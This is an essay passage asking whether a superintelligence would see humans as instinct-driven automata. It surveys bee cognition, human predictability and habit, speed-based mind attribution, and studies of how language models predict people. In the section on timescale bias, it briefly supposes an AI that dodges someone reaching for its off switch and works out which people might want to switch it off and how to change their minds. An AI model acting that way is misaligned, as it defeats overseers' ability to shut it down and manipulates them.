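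The researchers therefore hid the flower from the place where the ball started. With one barrier, about 80 per cent of a new group of bees succeeded. The evidence is weaker with three barriers. *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) reports no significant difference between the trained bees and a control group. The study's data release, *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), describes the control as having no flower to reach, so the bees in that test may have moved the ball to the end without aiming at anything.

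The last experiment had two hidden compartments. Thirty bees had seen which one contained the flower, and 23 got the ball into it. If each bee had an even chance of success, a result at least this good would occur about once in 380 experiments. But seven of the 23 had first taken the ball into the wrong compartment. Only 16 of the 30 went straight to the right one, about as many as would by guessing, so the better-than-chance result depends on the seven that switched. They may have noticed a mistake and corrected it, which would be impressive in an animal with a million neurons. But a bee that was only playing might also move from one compartment to the other. Testing bees that had never seen where the flower was would help to decide between these explanations.

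"We are not claiming that bees think like humans," Loukola said in the University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*. Lars Chittka, who worked on several of the earlier experiments but not this one, goes further and describes humans as surrounded by other kinds of thinking beings. A few bees ignored the ball and hung from the ceiling to reach the flower, which Bhambore calls cheating. A creature restricted to one fixed solution wouldn't have done that either. Bumblebees seem to have a little of a thinking being's ability to deal with new situations, but there is not much evidence yet that they act on reasons or revise them.

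Other recent work is also consistent with a mixture of routine and flexibility. In *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues...* (Jeschke, Stahlsmeier and colleagues, 2026), bees flew down a tunnel with a transparent barrier, and a light changed colour when they hit the barrier. Once the barrier was gone, bees that saw the pre-collision colour still avoided the previously blocked side in 81 per cent of their choices. Bees have inborn reflexes for avoiding collisions, and here they also used a learned cue. Individual bees also differ, as Fabre's wasps did. In *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less* (McWaters, Kearsley and colleagues, 2026), the bees with the most regular foraging habits were worse at getting into flowers of unfamiliar shapes.

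### How predictable people are

An observer who only tracked where people went might easily conclude that they follow fixed routines. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues analysed three months of records showing roughly where 50,000 people were whenever they used their mobile phones. A typical user's next location was uncertain by only about 0.8 bits to an observer who knew all the places the user had been and in what order. This is the same uncertainty as in a random choice between about 1.7 places (2^0.8).

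They then worked out the highest success rate, Π, that any method of prediction could reach. For somebody who visits *N* places, with *S* bits of uncertainty remaining, it satisfies

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

If *S* is 0.8 and *N* is 64, Π is about 0.93. The average across all users was also 93 per cent, and hardly anybody was below 80 per cent, even among people who travelled a lot.

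That figure is an upper limit on accuracy, not one that a forecaster achieved. It also includes many easy cases, because somebody who is at home at three in the morning will almost certainly be there at four. In *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility* (2018), Andrea Cuttone, Sune Lehmann and Marta González used precise location data from more than 400 people and found it much harder to predict where a person would go next than where they would be in the next period of time. Between 20 and 25 per cent of moves were to a place the person had not yet visited during the study, which a forecast based only on their past locations could not have named. People visited about 70 per cent of places only once.

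Location is also a crude measure of behaviour. Two surgeons who go to the same hospital every morning look the same in phone location data, but one may spend the day performing routine operations and the other developing a new procedure.

### Centaur

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues tried to predict human decisions more directly with Centaur, a model they presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They wrote out the results of 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then trained Meta's language model Llama to predict what each participant chose.

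In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did. It still predicted people's behaviour fairly well when Binz and colleagues replaced the spaceships in one gambling task with flying carpets, and when they added a third option to another task that originally had two.

Critics doubt that Centaur produces its answers the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven, and could give reaction times of a thousandth of a second. Wei Liu and Nai Ding, of Zhejiang University, changed the instructions in some tasks. Even when they told Centaur to pick one particular option every time, it tended to give the answers people had given to the original question. It seems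 to have relied partly on patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded.

If the critics are right, Centaur predicts people's behaviour without sharing their abilities or their limits. Forecasting a person's answer from their previous ten answers does not show that they gave it without thinking. The experiments were also well suited to prediction, since most of them asked people to choose repeatedly between a few options in a game with fixed rules. Nobody has shown that Centaur could predict what the same people would say if they stopped the experiment and complained that the game was badly designed.

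### Behaviour without thinking

Psychologists have also looked for human behaviour that works like a reflex, and for a time they seemed to have found a striking case. In 1996 John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked students to make sentences out of jumbled words, which for some students included words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle". The researchers then secretly timed each student's walk down the corridor. Students who had read the old-age words took about a second longer, on a walk of seven or eight seconds, and didn't know why. The words seemed to have set off slow walking much as a round object sets off egg retrieval in a goose.

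The effect has not held up. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives the original differences as 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, in two studies of 30 students each. With about 15 people in each group, a difference has to be roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. So if the true effect were small, a study of that size could detect it only by greatly overestimating it. Two years after the original studies, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues found differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance in their study.

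In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed the walk with infrared beams and found that reading the old-age words had no effect on its speed. In a second experiment, they led some of the experimenters to expect slow walking. Students who had read the words walked more slowly, but only in those experimenters' sessions. The experimenters' expectations had somehow affected the students' behaviour, which is another difficulty in finding out how automatic people are.

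A study from 1978 by Ellen Langer and colleagues gives a more mixed picture. An experimenter asked people at a photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy five pages and gave no reason, 60 per cent agreed. When she added that she had to make copies, which is no reason at all, 93 per cent agreed, almost exactly as many as when she said she was in a hurry. People seemed to react to the word "because" without listening to what followed. But when she wanted to copy twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference. Only 24 per cent agreed with or without it, against 42 per cent when she was in a hurry. They had started listening once the request might cost them something. (Later experiments by Valerie Folkes suggest that people pay some attention to the reason even when the request is small.)

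The better evidence for human rigidity is habit. In a 2002 study, Wendy Wood and colleagues had students record every hour what they were doing. About 43 per cent of it was things they did almost every day in the same place, often while thinking of something else. In a later study, David Neal, Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale kind as the fresh, although they said they didn't like it. They kept eating without the usual reason to, as the goose keeps drawing her bill back without the egg. When the researchers gave similar people stale popcorn in a meeting room, or asked them to eat with their non-dominant hand, they ate much less.

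Bees may also become more automatic with practice. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* lists a study in which bumblebees learned a rule about how two things were related, but after long training switched to repeating whatever had last brought a reward. Habit saves attention in both bees and humans, so it would be odd to count it against a mind. For example, a driver who had to think about every pedal movement would have less attention for the road.

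### Whether predictable people can be thinking

Even if a superintelligence could predict nearly everything we did, it would not follow that we act on instinct, as wasps do, because reasoning can also make behaviour predictable. If a hundred accountants add the same column of figures, we can predict nearly all of their totals because they can add. Their mistakes are much harder to predict. Unpredictability does not show reasoning either, since a roulette wheel is harder to predict than any accountant and does not reason.

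Dennett made a similar argument in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. It discusses the fear that people are sphexish too, in ways that we are not clever enough to notice. Dennett's answer accepts that people can be predictable. When the reasons for doing something are clear, a good reasoner will be predictable because he responds to them. Dennett wrote that nobody could get him to torture an innocent person by offering him a thousand dollars. Anyone who knows him can be sure he would refuse, because he can see what is wrong with doing it. He also points out that Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other when he broke with the Church, was not trying to avoid responsibility.

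The stuck wasp is different because she carries on when her routine has stopped making sense, and apparently doesn't notice. Hofstadter called the opposite quality "antisphexishness", which is roughly an alertness to one's own repetition. On this account, an observer who wants to know whether we think should pay more attention to what we do when a routine stops working than to how regular we are.

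The lockdowns of March 2020 disrupted most people's routines. Within a few weeks, hundreds of millions of people had stopped going to the places their phone records would have predicted. Many had not seen anyone ill with the virus. Unlike any wasp, they changed their behaviour because of what they had read and heard, and then argued about whether the reasons were good enough.

A creature that breaks out of a repeated routine has not necessarily noticed the repetition. The Peckhams' wasp broke out of hers after four rounds. Baerends suggested that in such cases the wasp's internal state makes several actions available, so she can switch from one to another without being aware that she has been repeating herself. Applying the lesson in other situations would be better evidence of noticing. The Peckhams' wasp needed as many rounds on the second day as on the first, but a man who has twice locked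 himself out leaves a key with a neighbour, and may well tell a friend to do the same.

People can also notice that they are repeating a behaviour and still fail to stop. Many smokers can explain why smoking is foolish and then light another cigarette. Someone who watched only their hands would think them as mechanical as the wasp, but what they say about smoking, and their efforts to hide the packet from themselves, show that they are not.

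Even good reasoning cannot break some loops. People with transient global amnesia, which usually passes within a day, stop forming new memories. They often ask what has happened, listen to the answer, and ask again a few minutes later in nearly the same words. The question is sensible each time, and they repeat it because they can't remember asking it, not because they can't reason. Likewise, a wasp that kept no memory of the previous round could not know that she had already checked the burrow.

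A superintelligence would have ruts of its own. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. So no machine can reliably detect every endless loop, whether in other programs or in itself. A superintelligence could still detect loops much better than we can, and might find some of our habits as absurd as we find the wasp's. But if being liable to undetected ruts were enough to make something an automaton, the superintelligence would be one too.

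### Judging a creature by one routine

Fabre, whom Darwin called "inimitable", was an excellent observer and far more intelligent than his wasps, but he still formed the wrong general picture of their behaviour, even though he had seen the evidence against it. He learned a good deal about one wasp by moving her cricket forty times, but a few trials in the next colony showed that others of her species could do better. He would have learned still more by watching what wasps do on a slope.

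A superintelligence could make the same mistake with much more data. Suppose it knew people mainly through a short-video app. It would see billions of people swipe, watch for a few seconds and swipe again, often for hours, and it could learn to choose videos that kept them swiping. It would have more records than any biologist has had of any animal, but nearly all of them would show one routine, in a setting designed to keep that routine going. It might predict their swiping very well and still know almost nothing about what they did after they put down their phones.

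## How differences in speed affect the judgement

An observer can also misjudge a creature that lives at a different speed. The British scientist James Lovelock raised this possibility in *Novacene* (2019), where he predicts that today's AI systems will give rise to cyborgs, his term for beings that design and build themselves. In an extract published by Nautilus, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he suggests that they would probably see us as we see plants, "locked in an extraordinarily slow process of perception and action".

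### Lovelock's plants and Musk's tree

Lovelock expected the cyborgs to think and act about 10,000 times faster than people. In the Science Focus interview *James Lovelock*, he explained that signals travel about 10,000 times more slowly along neurons than along copper wire, and added that people are faster than plants by about the same factor.

Signals travel about two million times faster in copper than in the fastest nerve fibres (about 200,000 kilometres a second compared with 100 metres a second), a much larger gap than Lovelock's 10,000. But neither ratio measures how much faster a computer would think, because it may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same conclusion. Lovelock's figure is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. His comparison with plants is about right for at least one movement, since a seedling takes a few hours to bend towards a window and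 a person takes about a second to turn and look at it.

For a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours, one human second would last 2 hours and 47 minutes, and one day about 27 years. A person speaking at 160 words a minute would say roughly one word an hour. A person walking down the street would cover about half a metre an hour, about as fast as the tip of the minute hand on a kitchen clock. The observer would have to look away and back to notice any movement.

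Elon Musk made a similar comparison in August 2019, in a public debate in Shanghai with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. According to the full text in Boreham and Ding's *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans*, Musk said that a millisecond is an eternity to a powerful enough computer, and that our speech would sound to it like "very slow, tonal wheezing", rather like whale sounds. He said the computer would get impatient, because dealing with us would be "like talking to a tree". Five years later, Fortune (2024) reported that he still expected AI to get "bored" waiting for us.

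Neither Musk nor Lovelock was arguing that humans don't think. Musk was explaining why his company Neuralink wants to connect brains to computers, and he was complaining about how little information the computer would get from us each second. His other comparison, to whales, counts against the insect view, since most people believe that whales have minds, however slow their calls are. Lovelock accepts that we perceive and act, and elsewhere in the same extract he compares us to a much-loved dog. He also denied that cyborgs would find us dull, telling Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, that people take their children to an arboretum to look at the trees. That is a reason to hope that fast minds would value us, but people can value trees without believing that trees think.

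The idea that speed changes how the living world looks is older than computers. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), describes calculations from a lecture by the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer. If we could notice 10,000 separate events in a second instead of about ten, and a lifetime still held the same number of impressions, we would live for less than a month. Somebody born in winter would believe in summer only as we believe in the heat of the Carboniferous era, and animals would move too slowly for us to see the motion. To a being a thousand times slower than us, mushrooms would seem to appear from nowhere and the sun would cross the sky like a meteor. In the lecture, which he included in a collection in 1864, Baer asked which view of living nature is right and how to apply it to the study of insects.

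Von Baer's short-lived people could not see animals move, but they could work out that the animals were moving. One of them might note that a horse had its left foreleg in the air, look again after what felt like several minutes, and find the leg back on the ground. Differences in speed limit what an observer can perceive directly much more than what it can find out.

### Timescale bias in people

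Speed seems to influence people's judgements of whether something has a mind. *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007) reports four studies of timescale bias, the tendency to see more mind in things that move at about human speed.

In the first study, 240 people rated 22 things, including rocks, vines, sloths, horses and hummingbirds. They marked one line to show how fast each thing moves and another to show how much it appears to have a mind. The closer something's speed was to a human's, the more mind people tended to see in it. Even among plants, the Venus flytrap, which snaps shut, scored 32 out of 115 for mind, while the sunflower scored 11. An animal's brain weight did not predict its mind rating. But animals that move at about our speed, such as dogs, may resemble us in other ways too, so this study alone could not show that speed was the cause.

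The next two studies therefore changed only the speed. Sixty-three students watched short films of robots, moving shapes and toy figures. Each film had a version at roughly the pace of human movement, a slow version and a fast one, with speeds ranging from about a fourteenth of normal to eight times normal. The students saw the most thought and intention in the human-paced versions and the least in the fast ones. Another 49 students watched pedestrians on a city street walking at a normal speed, about half that speed or one and a half times that speed. They rated the normal-speed walkers as the most intelligent, the most competent and the most likely to have a mind, but here the slow walkers rated lowest, not the fast ones.

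The fourth study tested whether absolute or relative speed matters. Ninety-four students watched a cartoon of a purple blob oozing down a street and eating objects. The blob's speed was the same in every version, but the people in the background moved at the same speed as the blob, about three times faster, or at a third of its speed. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when it moved at the same speed as the people. Of the four results, this is the most interesting for predicting how an AI would see us, but it is also the weakest, because it was on the edge of statistical significance and the background speed accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

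Morewedge and colleagues suggest that people have this bias because working out what something is thinking is useful only if it moves at about their own pace. Nobody can dodge or catch a much faster creature, so a fixed rule such as "Run away!" works better than speculating about its motives. Something very slow is so easy to get round that its plans don't matter. The bias may also help people to learn, since they can copy only actions done at speeds they can manage themselves.

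Seven years later, Jesse Preston, one of the original researchers, and two colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014). They pointed out that the earlier studies had asked mainly about good qualities, such as intelligence. Scheming and deceiving also take a mind, so if people see more mind in walkers moving at normal speed, they should also think them more capable of scheming.

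They showed the original street films to 96 students and found the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 7, normal walkers scored 4.59 for positive traits, against 4.24 for slow walkers and 4.12 for fast ones. For negative traits, normal walkers scored 3.92, against 4.21 for slow walkers and 4.46 for fast ones. The students apparently just liked people who walked at a normal speed and thought better of them in general, which psychologists call a halo effect. Slow walkers struck them as lonely and nervous, but also as patient and no less clever than anyone else. In a pilot study, 51 other students rated slow, normal and fast walkers as almost equally conscious (5.16, 5.24 and 5.22).

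So for human walkers, the bias seems to be mostly a matter of liking. Hernandez and colleagues tested only films of people, and they say speed may still affect whether we see any mind at all in robots and animals. None of these experiments used speeds anywhere near 10,000 times faster or slower than ours, so we can learn little from them about how strong the bias would be across such a gap.

### Whether a superintelligence would share the bias

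Taken at face value, Morewedge and colleagues' explanation implies that a superintelligence would overlook our minds. If it ran 10,000 times faster than us, someone reaching for the off switch would seem to take hours to get there. It could therefore always get out of our way, and would not need to guess what we were about to do.

A machine might also need to understand people for reasons other than dodging them. If it wanted to prevent anyone from trying to switch it off, it would have to know which of several million people might want to, and what might change their minds. It would also have to deal with things that people do slowly and together, such as passing a law. Gardeners watch plants closely even though plants are slow, and they would presumably watch more closely if plants could organize against them.

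The explanation also concerns how evolution may have shaped human perception, and an AI does not share that history. It might still pick up the bias from human writing. If it did, and the blob experiment is a guide, it would judge our speed against whatever it was used to. An AI that spent nearly all its time with other AIs might find us sluggish, while one that worked mainly with people would treat human speed as normal.

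A superintelligence could also correct for the difference in speed by recording us and replaying the recording at any rate it liked. Morewedge and colleagues remark that a plant in a time-lapse film may look as if it wants to reach the sunlight. In the 1870s, Charles Darwin and his son Francis tracked the tips of shoots without film, by marking their positions on a sheet of glass at intervals and joining the dots. Although plants move slowly, Darwin compared the tip of a root to the brain of a simple animal.

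Time-lapse films have made plants look more purposeful, but they have not persuaded many people that plants think. A bean shoot that circles until it touches a pole looks as if it is feeling its way, yet at any speed it never does anything that looks like answering an objection. If a superintelligence sped up a recording of a planning meeting, it would see people raising objections, others answering them, and the plan changing as a result. Once the speeds match, the observer has to judge people and plants by what they do, and they do very different things.

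The content of what people say does not depend on how fast they say it. Around 1800, a letter from London to Calcutta took about half a year, so a merchant who asked his partner a question might wait a year for the answer. That is more than ten million times longer than the fraction of a second people usually take to answer in conversation, but the merchant still treated his partner as somebody with plans and reasons. He knew that the delay came from the ship, not from his partner. A superintelligence would likewise know that much of our delay comes from nerves and muscles.

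Current language models hardly encounter human slowness. A model usually receives a message only when the person has finished it, and does no computing for that conversation while it waits. It can't tell a pause of one second from a pause of a week unless it is given the time. Musk's impatient computer would have to be a different kind of system, one that kept running between our words and had no other work to do.

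### What waiting costs

A system that runs continuously could still lose a lot of thinking time by waiting for us. If it thinks 10,000 times faster than we do, it could do nearly 28 hours' worth of human thinking during a ten-second answer. A computer processor may have to wait tens of millions of cycles for data from a spinning hard disk, so the operating system gives it other work until the data arrives. A superintelligence could likewise work on something else while it waits for us to answer a question.

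Some decisions can't wait for a human to answer. A machine that has to change a price within a hundredth of a second can't ask its customers what they think is fair, so it has to predict how they will react. The more of a superintelligence's decisions were like this, the less often it would talk to us, and talking to us is one of the best ways to find out that we can reason. Speed could therefore lead it to underrate us even if it had no bias against slow beings.

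People also give out little information per second, which adds to the problem. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits per second. They base this on how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. For example, a very good typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second.

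Slow fingers do not seem to explain the limit. In one kind of contest, players study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing about 65 bits. One record-breaking player memorised the arrangement in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The other rates Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 bits per second for memorising ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Human senses take in about a billion bits per second, and nobody knows why so little of this affects what we do.

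Musk guessed that people communicate at a few hundred bits per second, which is probably too high. Zheng and Meister predict that a brain implant would not help him much, because he would still have only about 10 bits per second to send, and a telephone can handle that.

The figure of one bit per character is based on how well people can guess the next letter of a text. A superintelligence might guess better. It would then learn less from each letter, so the same typing would give it less than 10 bits per second of new information.

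A low rate of output is poor evidence that somebody isn't thinking. A jury may argue for three days and then return a verdict of guilty or not guilty, which carries at most one bit of information. An observer who knew only the verdict and how long it took might well conclude that jurors think extremely slowly.

The estimate also depends on what the observer counts as noise. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that pressing a different key counts as information, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, because the text stays the same. An observer interested in the typist as well as the text might learn a lot from how long she hesitated before typing "I resign". The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover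 from a trip. However, he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which matter most in judging whether we think.

Bits per second don't put people in a different class from insects either. Zheng and Meister looked for a measurement of a whole fly's output and couldn't find one. From published data on how a tethered fly turns when its surroundings rotate, they calculated a rate of 0.62 bits per second, but this covers only one aspect of its flight. Another neuroscientist, Martin Wiener, told The New York Times that flying insects might turn out to handle much more information than people do. Even if they do, few people will conclude that flies think better than humans.

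Our low output would also make it easy for a superintelligent AI to listen to everyone at once, though it would have to wait a long time for any one of us to finish a sentence. Musk put a computer's rate of communication at about a terabit, or a trillion bits, per second. If all eight billion people spoke at once, at 10 bits per second each, they would produce about 80 billion bits per second, which is less than a tenth of that. Someone who produced 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would produce about 30 billion bits, which the computer could receive in about 0.03 seconds.

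Zheng and Meister worry less about whether machines will listen to us than about whether we will get in their way. They expect that once the last human driver has retired, engineers will rebuild roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second. They advise people to keep off those roads, just as snails should keep off motorways.

### Many agents or one fast mind

Zheng and Meister also point out that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Current AI systems don't have this limit, and part of their speed advantage comes from working on many things at once.

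On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the 88 hours do not include some of the human thinking behind the result.

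Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours worked a total of 880,000 hours, so a single agent working at the same pace without a break would have needed about a hundred years. This probably overestimates the work the proof required, since many agents must have followed dead ends or repeated each other's work.

One mind running 10,000 times faster than one of these agents could also have fitted a hundred years of work into 88 hours. Someone who saw only the result could not tell which system had produced it, but the two would experience an interruption by a human very differently, if they experienced anything. Chatbots write perhaps ten to fifty times faster than people talk. If the agents worked at about that pace, a five-second question would be to one of them what a wait of a few minutes at most is to a person. For the single fast mind, the equivalent wait would be 10,000 times longer, or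 nearly six days even at the lower figure.

Adding more agents makes an AI system more productive without making people seem any slower to each agent. A fast system could also slow part of itself down. People can't slow their thoughts to the pace of a plant, but a program can run at any speed up to its maximum, or pause until something happens. To find out whether a person can think, a superintelligence could assign one agent in 10,000 to talk to her at her pace while the rest kept working.

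## How present AI systems model people

No superintelligence exists to study, but researchers have tested how current language models predict human behavior and how they rank humans against animals and machines. When the models' predictions are wrong, they often overestimate how rational people are, which is the opposite mistake from treating people as instinct-driven, like insects.

### Predicting what people choose

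The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024). The researchers asked language models to predict how people had answered nearly 10,000 gambling problems. A problem might offer a choice between $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. One simple standard of rationality is to choose the option with the higher expected value, or average payout. By that standard the 50% chance is better, because it is worth $5 on average, though many people would rather have the $4.

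When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The predictions matched people's real choices much less closely, with a correlation of 0.61. The real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions matched neither the rule nor the real choices closely, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seems to have ignored the probabilities.

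The instructions may explain some of this. They told the models that the person's goal was to maximise the dollars received, which strongly hints at the expected-value rule. They also said that the person would get a tenth of any winnings as a bonus, and nothing if the result was negative. Suppose the choice is between a sure $1 and a coin toss for winning or losing $10. The expected-value rule favours the sure dollar, but under these terms the toss is worth 50 cents to the player on average and the sure dollar only 10 cents. Some choices that break the rule would therefore be sensible.

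Liu and colleagues also told GPT-4o that a monkey was choosing. Its step-by-step predictions became less rational, and they matched real human choices better (0.63) than its predictions for men and women of various ages did (0.53 to 0.55). This suggests that the model overestimated how rational people's choices are. It doesn't show that people gamble like monkeys, since the study didn't test any monkeys.

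A second experiment worked backwards, from choices to wants. Someone who picks a bag holding one black sweet over a bag of four other colours probably likes black sweets. Someone who had only one bag to choose from has told us nothing. Psychologists often model such inferences by supposing that a person chooses option *j* with probability

P(*j*) = exp(U*ⱼ*) / Σ exp(U*ₖ*)

where U*ⱼ* is the total value the person puts on that option's contents. Better options are more likely, but mistakes are possible. Bayes' rule then gives the likely values from the observed choice. Models and people ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one showed a liking for a particular sweet, and GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human one. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational model. People overrate one another's rationality too, it seems, and the models make the same assumption.

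These models take what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards people. They treat a person's choice as evidence of what that person wants, and if anything they take the stance too far.

### Whether newer models do better

A guessing game tests how much reasoning a player expects from the others. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If they have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and each further step of reasoning lowers it, first to 15 and eventually to 0. In experiments, people most often guess around 22 to 33.

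HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes a study in which AI models played a game and overestimated their human opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists. The models often lost by playing "too smart". They included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

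Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models and varied the opponents. Of the 28, 21 typically guessed about 20 when told they were playing humans and 0 or slightly more when told they were playing other AIs. Guessing 20 makes sense if the other players are expected to average 30. These models therefore treated people as taking a step or two of reasoning. That is roughly right, but because the closest guess wins, even slightly overestimating people's reasoning can be enough to lose.

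Kim concludes that the 21 models are self-aware and rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. There is little evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs. Telling the models that their opponents were AIs "like you" lowered their average guess by only about one point, and the median guess did not change for 13 of the 21. The difference between their guesses against humans and against AIs is large, but it could come from their training text, since textbooks give 0 as the answer for perfectly rational players and report much higher guesses from real ones. In any case, a model that predicts people will reason two steps ahead, rather than indefinitely, is still treating them as able to reason.

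More recent models also have difficulty predicting people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, against records of real people playing economic games and answering personality questionnaires. Given 49 of a person's 50 answers and five options for the missing one, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 49 per cent. In the guessing game, the two best models each won 17 per cent of their sessions against the human records. How good that is depends on the number of players, since ten equally skilled players would each win 10 per cent. One of the two was GPT-4.1, which does not reason step by step before answering. The later GPT-5.6 Sol won only 10 per cent, but Claude Opus 5 won 16 per cent. Newer models therefore don't always do worse, as they might if extra reasoning made them play too cleverly.

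Detailed information about a person improves a language model's predictions of their answers less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people by giving a language model, usually GPT-4.1, each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, random answers scored 0.629, the model with no personal information scored 0.734, and the twins scored 0.748. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

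The twins were too rational as well. They showed perfect knowledge where their human counterparts made mistakes, and they chose more of the answers that require a good grasp of numbers. They reproduced one human weakness, the tendency to stick with whatever option is already selected, in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the classic version was described in the models' training data. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that models copy human biases from their training text even where the text explicitly describes them as biases, which it calls "LLM see, LLM do". So a model that shows a famous human bias may have memorised a result about people and still be unable to predict when real people will make mistakes.

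### Whether models think we are all alike

Language models seem to have some trouble telling people apart, much as people do with ants. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the leading general-purpose models' answers varied only 53 to 70 per cent as much as people's real answers. Peng and colleagues found that AI "twins" of particular people varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of 164 measures. They also found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model given only basic facts, such as age, income and political party, than to those of the actual person.

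This is weaker evidence than it looks, because good forecasts of uncertain outcomes vary less than the outcomes themselves. If forecasts have a correlation of *r* with the outcomes, they should vary *r* times as much as the outcomes to minimise squared error, so a correlation of 0.5 means half as much variation. Weather forecasters predict average temperatures for next July even though they know that some Julys are hotter than others. This explanation works less well when the task is to reproduce the behaviour of a whole crowd, since a good simulation should include the unusual people.

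Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, came much closer to the real variety, at 93 per cent, but ranked only 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals. A superintelligence could presumably match the variety and predict individuals well. Until it did both, it might estimate accurately how much people vary and still predict any one person imprecisely.

### Keeping track of what others know

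Knowing what someone believes, especially when they believe something false, helps in treating them as a thinking being. Language models have done well for some time on written questions about what people believe. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested models on nested beliefs, such as "I think that you believe that she knows", in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. GPT-4, now an old model, matched adults overall and outperformed them on questions with six levels of nesting.

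A model might do well on written questions only because it is familiar with such questions. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, therefore used a game in which two copies of a model must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy plays a person with a given profession. In an invented example, a baker and a gardener see "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, "herbs" is a sensible choice for both. If only the baker knows both professions, the baker should pick "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick "time".

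Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. Most of the 13 other models made it in only about 20 to 30 per cent of games in the second, often because the better-informed player did not account for the other knowing less. Even Gemini did poorly in the third situation unless it was instructed to consider what its partner knew. These mistakes resemble those of a small child who assumes that everybody knows what the child knows. Confusing another player's knowledge with one's own in this way is different from failing to recognise that the other player has a mind.

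In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can act on what other agents know, as well as answer questions about it. They put several AI agents in a simulated house, where each could see only part of what was going on and send only limited messages. For example, if one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm that it is there, the first may need to tell the second. On the hardest tasks, none of the seven leading models succeeded in all three attempts, but they correctly answered an average of 45 per cent of questions about what the other agents knew.

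Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what others know but can't reliably use it. The comparison is not quite fair, since completing a task three times in a row is a stricter standard than an average score. When the standard is the same, part of the gap remains on the hard tasks, where the Gemini Pro model they tested completed 6.7 per cent of its attempts and passed the questions 63.3 per cent of the time. The gap reversed on the ordinary tasks, where the model completed 39.2 per cent of its attempts and passed the questions 27.5 per cent of the time. The generator of the hard tasks had learned mainly from examples that leading models had failed, which probably explains much of this difference.

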